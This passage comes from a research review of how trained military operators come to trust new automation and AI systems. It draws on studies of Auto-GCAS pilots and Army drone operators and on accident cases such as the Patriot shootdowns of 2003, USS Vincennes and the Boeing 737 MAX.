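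Earlier collision avoidance systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the warnings were prone to false alarms, that pilots could misread them or respond with the wrong manoeuvre, and that a warning was useless to a pilot who had passed out. Pilots who remembered the false alarms had reason to expect the same from the new system, which would take control of the aircraft instead of sounding an alert, and which they could switch off.

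The designers therefore tried to remove unwanted activations, which pilots call nuisances. Their first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid collisions. Earlier systems had judged danger by height above the ground, whereas the new one used time. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, and rated their anxiety. The designers used these flights to work out how long the system could wait. It takes control about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a pull-up would still clear the ground, by which time most pilots would already have acted.

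This was an attempt to prevent trust transfer by removing the fault pilots were most likely to expect. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms was the main reason the pilots trusted the system. The researchers did not compare pilots who had had many false alarms on older systems with pilots who had had few, so the interviews cannot show how much distrust pilots carried over from those systems.

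### What test pilots thought before their first flight

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues report further results from what appear to be the same 15 test pilots, at a time when ordinary squadrons had little experience of the system. Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how much they had trusted the system at first and how much they trusted it now, compared with what they thought it could do. Most had started with too little trust, which then rose to slightly below the system's capability.

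This is the opposite of what the perfect automation schema predicts. The pilots attributed it to their training, which teaches test pilots to be sceptical of anything new. Their memories may have exaggerated the change, since they typically had two and a half years' experience of the system by the time they drew the graph. The graph also compared trust with each pilot's own opinion of the system, so it cannot show whether that opinion was accurate.

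The pilots said that their respect for the engineers and managers who built the system had raised their trust in it before they flew it. They also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did. An army introducing a new console could therefore have an experienced operator demonstrate it, but this would raise trust whether or not the console was trustworthy.

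Koltai and colleagues also found pilots who believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS but had actually flown with other systems. They attribute the confusion to the military's heavy use of acronyms, the system's 30-year development, and the similar names of several systems. There were also rumours that Auto-GCAS did not work, based on crashes of aircraft that did not carry it. This is trust transfer based on a mistaken connection between systems. Keeping a familiar name for a new console could therefore lead operators to expect the old one's faults in it.

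### How F-16 pilots' trust rose

Ordinary F-16 pilots were divided about the system at first. Researchers tracked opinion in the squadrons from 2015 to 2018, and Lyons (2021) summarizes the results in *Trust Research in AFRL*.

| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust in the system | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
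| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high among nearly all pilots | About 34% |

In the first year pilots knew little about the system, and early faults made them uncertain about it. Some units flew with it switched off. Pilots' trust was related to how well they thought the system performed, how much they thought it would help them, and their scores on the perfect automation schema questionnaire. This is some evidence that general beliefs about machines affect pilots' trust in a real system while they still know little about it. However, the pilots had already flown with the system and heard stories about it, so the study did not measure default trust alone.

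Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) give a more favourable account of the first-year interviews in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They conclude that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Both accounts could be right, since moderate trust is appropriate for a new system that still has faults. Pilots tended to blame these faults on the hardware instead of the system's basic design, which seems to have limited the loss of trust. Similarly, the students in Dzindolet's study kept more trust in an aid when they knew why it might make mistakes.

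The saves did the most to change opinion. The system first saved an F-16 over Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. In May 2016 it saved a pilot who had blacked out during a practice fight with his instructor. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, he says that he had no narrowing of vision, the usual warning, and that he next remembered "just waking up and hearing 'recover'". This was probably the student's save, captured on video, that Lyons identifies as the tipping point in the second year. By the third year the video had become "kind of legendary".

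Most pilots came to trust the system without ever needing it. Even in the third year, about two-thirds had never experienced an activation. A pilot who makes 200 flights without an unwanted activation can be 95% confident that such activations occur on fewer than about 1.5% of flights, but those flights give no evidence about whether the system would work in an emergency. For that evidence, pilots depended on cases in which the system had saved other pilots and on training, where they used a related function to trigger the recovery manoeuvre themselves.

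In the second year, pilots became concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation. Their trust was very high in the third year even though engineers had not yet fixed the problem. Lyons explains that pilots understood it, could predict when it would happen and could do something about it. An air-defence operator might similarly be more tolerant of a console that mislabels one known type of aircraft than of one that makes fewer but unpredictable errors.

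The study cannot separate the causes of the rise, because the saves, the training and pilots' knowledge of the system all increased together. It also had no comparison group. Fewer pilots took part each year, and those who stopped answering may have been the ones who disliked the system. Lyons puts the total at about 500 F-16 pilots, which is less than the sum of the survey and interview numbers, so some pilots must have taken part more than once. The published averages do not track individuals.

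Pilots can also trust the system too much. Three of the 15 test pilots thought the system would change how pilots fly, and one admitted to being more comfortable flying lower because of it. The pilot's display shows two arrowheads that move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the system takes over. Pilots found the arrowheads helpful for predicting what the system would do, but some worried that others would use them to judge how close to the ground they could fly.

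Operators' trust in a new air-defence console might not rise in the same way. A save gives everyone in the squadron clear proof that the system worked, and the pilot survives to describe it. When a console labels an aircraft "friendly" and the aircraft flies on, the operator may never find out whether the label was right, so the most memorable evidence about the console would probably be its failures.

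### Army experiments on trust and reliance

Two experiments at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory varied how reliable an aid was and measured how serving operators responded. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2022), Wilson, Long and colleagues recruited 22 Army drone operators, aged about 28 with roughly six years' experience. The operators spent an hour in the Army's drone simulator searching for an important target in a crowded civilian area. They also had to try out a new aid that reported enemy armoured vehicles, and check each of its reports. The aid was right 90% of the time for half the operators and 70% of the time for the others.

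Two standard questionnaires found almost no difference in trust between the groups. The operators' initial trust may have been too firm for an hour's evidence to change, or they may have been too busy with the main search to notice how often the aid was wrong. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a real difference. The researchers had planned to test 34 operators, but the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted recruitment, and with 22 they could reliably detect only a very large difference (Cohen's *d* of about 1.25).

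Operators with the better aid did agree more strongly with two statements, one about the aid's consistency and one about believing it over themselves when uncertain. With so many statements in the questionnaires, a few differences could arise by chance. The operators took part in the evening, after working more than 12 hours, and those who felt most tired distinguished most sharply between a good aid and a poor one. This goes against the common worry that tired people accept what a machine tells them. But dividing 22 people by tiredness and by aid leaves fewer than four in each group on average.

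Familiarity does not guarantee reliance either. Wilson and colleagues cite operators of the Shadow, a small Army drone, who choose to land it manually instead of using its highly reliable automatic landing, even though the manual procedure involves a long checklist and more chances for human error.

The laboratory's later experiment measured reliance more closely. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025), Ranes, Vogl and Atchley gave 17 Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, four tasks to do at once on a computer. The aviators could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance dropped. They completed four trials of about five minutes each, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

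How often they handed over a task unprompted depended heavily on what the task was.

| Task | Trials in which the aviator chose to hand it over |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 87% |
| Tracking a target | 75% |
| Communications | 37% |
| Monitoring systems | 35% |

Aviators who were more inclined to trust automation in general also gave the automation higher trust ratings after using it, but neither measure predicted how much they relied on it. They were more likely to follow prompts when they felt busier, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored one. If air-defence operators behave similarly, a crowded radar screen could increase their reliance on a new console regardless of their default trust.

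Ranes and colleagues also asked aviators how often they already used automation. The answers predicted neither trust in the new automation nor reliance on it. This is one of the few direct tests of earlier experience in serving operators, but it is a weak test because frequency of use does not show whether the automation worked well for them. With 17 participants, the experiment could also reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.6 or more.

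The aviators used the 70% and 90% reliable automation about equally. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both were good enough to be worth using. Using the automation improved scores by about one point for every extra 10% of the time it was on. But five minutes is also a short time to notice the difference in reliability, especially while doing four tasks at once.

### AI systems now reaching operators

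The systems in the studies above were mostly conventional automation or simulated aids. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, divides the military uses of AI into analysing data, running autonomous vehicles and weapons, and supporting commanders' decisions. Misplaced trust becomes more dangerous in roughly that order, and each use depends on the ones before it. For example, a commander who follows an AI's plan also trusts the AI that interpreted the sensor data behind it.

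Image analysis is among the most established military uses of AI. In 2017 the US military started Project Maven to apply AI to surveillance images. The project led to the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources on one screen and helps staff find targets. Staff who move to it from older mapping and intelligence software face much the same problem as the air-defence operator, because a familiar-looking map may now show objects that a machine-learning system has identified.

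Operators may also have used AI without realizing it. Mayer points out that some radars and radios already use machine learning to choose frequencies, and that users seldom notice. An operator could therefore sincerely report never having worked with AI, and a survey comparing people with and without AI experience would put them in the wrong group.

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, are a more obvious new partner for pilots. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested 14 pilots with military backgrounds and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four drones from a tablet. The drones combined their sensor readings into a score for how likely each of five radar signals was to be a real target rather than a decoy. After acting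 on a score, participants learned whether it had been right.

Each participant flew four missions. The scores were accurate throughout one, misleading throughout another, accurate and then misleading in a third, and misleading and then accurate in the fourth. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew. It averaged 3.8 in the two missions that began with accurate scores and 2.4 in the two that began with misleading ones. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust for the rest of a mission, and that each new mission "reset" it.

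The evidence that trust resets that easily is indirect. Participants flew the missions in different orders to average out any carry-over, but this does not show that there was none. They may also have learned that the drones' accuracy changed between missions and stopped treating the previous mission as a guide. If trust does reset that easily, an operator's default trust in a new console might depend little on their trust in the old one.

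The evidence for anchoring also has problems. Average trust over a mission includes the ratings from before the accuracy changed, so a good start would raise the average even if trust fell as soon as the accuracy changed. The mission that began well also had more accurate scores overall, three out of five compared with two. The paper's table of missions contradicts its text about which mission was misleading throughout, and the conclusion makes sense only if the text is right.

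The pilots were more inclined than the novices to trust technology in general (3.96 out of 5 compared with 3.58). They were also much older (50 on average compared with 33). The test pilots whom Koltai and colleagues interviewed believed that younger pilots accept automation more easily because they grew up with video games. Scielzo and Lin's result does not support that belief, although their two groups differed in more than age.

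The US Army has begun measuring trust in the field. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme involving 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, and weapons that included armed drones and armed four-legged robots. The programme ranged from tabletop war games and virtual reality to mock battles and live firing. In one three-week exercise, soldiers rated their trust in an armed drone before and after training, and again after each of two stages of mock combat. Researchers could use such ratings to separate the trust soldiers bring with them from the trust they develop through training and use.

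The 2025 paper describes the methods but does not report how trust changed. It reports that the researchers wrote a questionnaire for the battlefield, which asked soldiers, among other things, to compare the AI with a human "battle buddy". In the analysis, the questions did not group together as questions about trust should, and the team plans to revise them.

The equipment also broke down. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and only four of six soldiers could finish practising with a robot because it malfunctioned. Soldiers who first use a new kind of weapon as an unfinished prototype may carry that experience over to the finished version and tell others about it, as F-16 pilots passed on rumours about Auto-GCAS.

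Other recent work on pilots concentrates on design. *Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, a 2022 study of the needs of the French Air Force, drew design principles from cases in which fighter pilots trusted an AI route planner too much or too little. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) concerns autopilots that manoeuvre a crewed fighter in combat while the pilot does other work. It looks for ways to help pilots divide their attention between that work and checking the autopilot. Both studies deal with trust in the new system and do not set out to compare it with pilots' earlier systems.

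### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given serving operators different earlier systems and then tested them all on the same new AI system. Some of the studies above came close. Wilson and colleagues' drone operators had qualified on either the Shadow or the larger Gray Eagle, and all then used the same kind of new aid, but the researchers did not compare the two groups. Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the Army had not assigned operators to the two drones at random. Mator and Piper planned to ask pilots whether a drone's error would affect their trust in a different type of drone on a future mission, but they did not plan to test the pilots with a different type.

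The Army's live-fire exercise has the most promising design. Its researchers split 18 soldiers into three groups and varied how often the armed drone succeeded for each group. If they had then given every soldier the same unfamiliar robot and asked how much they trusted it before seeing it act, any difference between the groups would have been evidence of trust transfer.

However, six soldiers per group would be far too few. A study comparing two groups needs about 64 people in each, or 128 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect (Cohen's *d* of 0.5). That is more than four times as many as in any of the experiments on pilots or drone operators described here, but fewer than the number of F-16 pilots researchers interviewed in a single year.

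## Accidents involving trained operators

Accidents show how operators behave when their mistakes can kill people, which experiments cannot allow. Official investigators sometimes reconstruct these accidents second by second. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses three cases: the Patriot missile system in 2003, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* in 1988, and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In all three, trained operators brought something from earlier equipment or service. Carried-over trust is a good explanation only for the Patriot case, where it was one of many causes.

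### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot shoots down ballistic missiles and aircraft from the ground. In semi-automatic mode, its computer picks out threats but fires only when an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to an older system, Safeguard. Safeguard was designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistaken identifications are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

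That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception. Hawley writes that the Army became overconfident after the war and began to rely too much on automatic mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute over how well Patriot had performed. One battery had failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, the battery's computer had lost precision because it had been running for so long. Even so, by 2002 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

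The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that Patriot crews' prewar training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on recognizing generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The Army's own board of inquiry criticized the training for emphasizing "rote drills" over critical thinking.

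Operators of the Patriot missile defense system needed to doubt it more in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Patriot detects every missile and mistakes one in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile. In an attack with 90 missiles and 900 friendly flights, about one alarm in 1,000 would be false. With 9 missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, nearly one alarm in three would be false. An operator who trusted the alarms equally in both situations could have well-calibrated trust in the first and far too much in the second, even though the machine is the same.

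Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. As the aircraft descended, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably lost power without alerting the crew. The battery also lacked one set of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through another battery.

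The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed the rules for self-defence. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed. Trust in the system helps explain why they did not wait, but a more sceptical crew would have had little other information to check the classification against.

Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Nobody died, and the incident does not show how much Patriot operators trusted their own system.

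About a week after that, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Since the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept launchers on standby so they could check targets again before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer intended only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile hit the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent target.

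Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The fatal error was therefore partly a mistake about what the system would do. Commanders had introduced the procedure in use because they trusted the system less, but someone who distrusts a machine can still forget which mode it is in.

The Defense Science Board also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly in the three incidents, as it had in many exercises, and that the links between air-defence systems were weak. It recommended giving operators more control over Patriot. Hawley puts more weight on how the Army prepared people. He argues that the Army trusted the automation naively, trained crews too little, and failed to recognize that supervising an automatic system is a different job from controlling one by hand.

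If trust in Patriot did carry over from 1991, it did so mostly through the Army rather than through individual operators. The wars were twelve years apart, and the Army had reduced the experience level of its crews in between, so many operators in 2003 probably knew of the earlier success only from others. *Machine Failing* adds that many of Patriot's identification problems were well known to its operators. Some operators may therefore have followed their training despite doubts.

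The Army has since accepted that Patriot can be wrong. It now trains crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaches them to question the computer's identifications. The Berlin experiments, which tested the effect of seeing failures during training, support this approach. In 2017, though, Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that operators left the job before they became truly proficient.

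### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar, computers and displays. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the data Aegis recorded with what the crew reported.

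Aegis showed the airliner climbing continuously and reaching almost 13,000 feet when the first missile left the ship. But in the last minute or so, an operator repeatedly told the captain's air-defence adviser that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The adviser could have checked this on the display in front of him but did not. He later said of the colleagues who made such reports, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain did not usually consult his own altitude display either, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it.

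The adviser and the captain trusted people over the Aegis system, which had the correct altitude. This is nearly the reverse of automation bias. The investigation concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information.

The crew accepted one misleading reading from their equipment and overlooked a series of correct ones, so neither high nor low trust in Aegis explains both errors. They first identified the aircraft as an F-14 because a device that reads transponder signals briefly displayed a code associated with Iranian fighters. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner, but the device kept receiving signals from near the airport because its listening range had to be moved by hand.

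Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in comments attached to the investigation, said nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew had to work that out from its altitude, speed, course and signals. They therefore did not overrule a correct label, which the air-defence operator might do with a new console.

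Expectation explains the pattern better. Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airport, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. An Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. The captain also carried over a misleading expectation about airliners from earlier service, rather than trust in a machine. The airliners he had watched in the Gulf kept close to the centre of their air corridors, so he was suspicious when this one was three or four miles off, although the corridor was 20 miles wide.

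The crew was under stress and had little time to correct the mistake. The captain made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at high speed threw equipment around the control room. The investigators suggested that the operator who reported the descent had unconsciously distorted the data to match the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

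The captain of another American ship, the frigate USS *Sides*, noted that the same aircraft was at 11,000 feet, judged it no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere. Some of his crew thought it was an airliner. The comparison is rough because the aircraft was not heading for *Sides*, which made it easier for those aboard to stay calm.

*Machine Failing* describes later research that puts more of the blame on the displays. The senior officers' large screens did not show altitude, and no display showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who helped develop Aegis in the 1970s, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of the rate of change in altitude. Someone might also have read out the aircraft's shrinking distance as its altitude, a possibility the official investigators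 had also raised.

In a later reconstruction, the error came from a change in the airliner's track number. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then replaced it with 4131, which *Sides* had assigned. If crew members asked about the old number, they could have received the altitude of a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. The official investigation found no mix-up involving the new number on the shared data link, but that does not rule out confusion over the old one.

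The displays and the crew's expectations probably both contributed to the mistake. A confusing display can explain the first false report of a descent, and the belief that an F-14 was attacking can explain why nobody checked it. Telling the crew to trust automation less would not have corrected either problem.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that pilots already knew. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, and on a third that narrowly avoided a crash, new flight-control software called MCAS activated when it should not have. Boeing had added MCAS to keep the aircraft stable and help prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Pilots moved to the MAX from earlier 737s with limited extra training, which did not cover MCAS.

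These pilots had good reason to expect the MAX to behave like the aircraft they knew, but that expectation is different from trust. A pilot could expect two aircraft to respond the same way and consider both unreliable. Pilots who did not know MCAS existed could not trust or distrust it, and even someone with a very low opinion of automation could have been surprised by it.

The same could happen to the air-defence operator. Aegis has a function that removes tracks from the screen when they match its criteria for false ones, such as those caused by weather. If a new console did this and nobody told the operator, they might assume from an empty screen that nothing was in the sky. They could make this mistake no matter how carefully they checked the labels that did appear.

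Trust may have mattered in another way, because pilots who moved to the MAX had to rely on Boeing and their airlines to tell them about important changes. But this is trust in organizations, not in automation, and Kahn and colleagues present no evidence about how strong it was. They also say that Boeing may have broken its own principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience.

Boeing had also misjudged how pilots would respond. Kahn and colleagues quote a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that pilots responded differently on the three flights. Their responses did not match the assumptions behind Boeing's safety assessment on any of the flights.

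A similar problem arose in 2017, when the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. *Machine Failing* quotes the Navy's review, which criticized designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators "trained and proficient in operating legacy equipment". In cases like these, telling operators exactly what has changed would help more than teaching them to be more sceptical of machines.

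### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that institutions can create automation bias. They consider the two systems very similar and say people use them differently because of doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight.

| What the automation does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks aircraft, while people identify them | Manual identification | Manual identification |
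| Identifies aircraft | Automatic identification mode | Separate rules that the crew can switch on one at a time or together |
| Picks out threats for people to engage | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" |

The Army made the last of these the default for Patriot, while the Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual warns them that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may not be working properly.

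An operator who moves from a Navy ship to an Army battery could find a similar machine with very different rules for using it. Those rules can create default trust. Recruits who trust a new console because their instructors told them to are relying on the Army's judgement, not on evidence that the console is accurate. That judgement may rest on the Army's experience with an older system.

Doctrine can also determine reliance without changing what anyone believes. In automatic mode, a sceptical operator who does nothing relies on the machine as much as a trusting one does. Conversely, after the F/A-18 was lost in Iraq, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission. This immediately ended their reliance on Patriot's automatic engagement, whatever the crews thought of it.

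The comparison is weaker as evidence that doctrine caused the accidents. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so its warning could be a response to that accident. Kahn and colleagues also compare just one Navy accident with one series of Army accidents 15 years later, and they have no measurements of how much the operators trusted either system.

The two services also had different jobs. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and poor communications, while the captain of *Vincennes* had almost four minutes and a large team. A service that must stop ballistic missiles has more reason to make automatic fire the default. The machines may also differ more than the table shows. Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode as all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence the computer's decisions. Aegis crews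 can switch on some functions without others and limit some to a particular area, which makes it easier to rely on the system only where it works well.

Even with these weaknesses, the comparison shows a difference between organizations that experiments on personal trust alone would miss.

### The limits of accident evidence

People who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate how easily someone could have prevented it. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to ready, on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias.

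Warnings from before an accident are less open to this objection. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley described the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The US General Accounting Office had finished its interviews for a critical report on the testing of Aegis and other systems months before *Vincennes* fired. But an accurate warning of danger doesn't necessarily show which cause mattered most.

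The Tornado inquiry lists eight contributing factors, only one of which concerns doctrine and training. A working transponder would have prevented the shootdown even if the crew trusted the system very much. Tighter criteria for classifying missiles, or a different route back to base, might also have prevented it. Investigators can identify many conditions that had to coincide, but they cannot measure from a single accident how much each one raised the risk.

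Researchers also have to infer trust from behaviour, because no one measures operators' trust just before an accident. Operators' memories are a poor substitute for such measurements. One *Vincennes* crew member recalled seeing the airliner at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away, which seemed to support the reports that it was descending. The recordings showed that it reached that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

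Investigators may also look mainly at the people closest to the accident. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page report on *Vincennes* and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. It argues that military officers often run such inquiries and want to avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the equipment. This could lead investigators to give too much weight to operators' attitudes and too little to design.

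Investigators study failures, which is the most serious limitation of this evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 crews have high default trust in a new console and 200 have low trust, and that 1% of each group has an accident. Investigators would find high trust in eight of the ten accidents, even though it made no difference to the risk. To detect an effect, they would also need to know how common high trust was among crews that had no accident.

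Such a count would have to include Patriot's successes in Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot probably destroyed all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, and none of them caused any damage or deaths. Crews who trusted the system enough to let it work quickly may have saved lives, but nobody has worked out how many of these successes depended on trust. Too little trust could also have done harm. Hawley says the restrictions imposed after the F/A-18 was lost effectively took Patriot out of the war, since there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. No more missiles came, so the restrictions did not lead to an accident that could be investigated.

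Military exercises could supply some of the missing cases, because the organizers know which targets are hostile and can observe every crew. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. If testers also recorded which systems each operator had used before and how much the operator trusted the new one at the start, they could count both the correct decisions and the mistakes that followed from trust.
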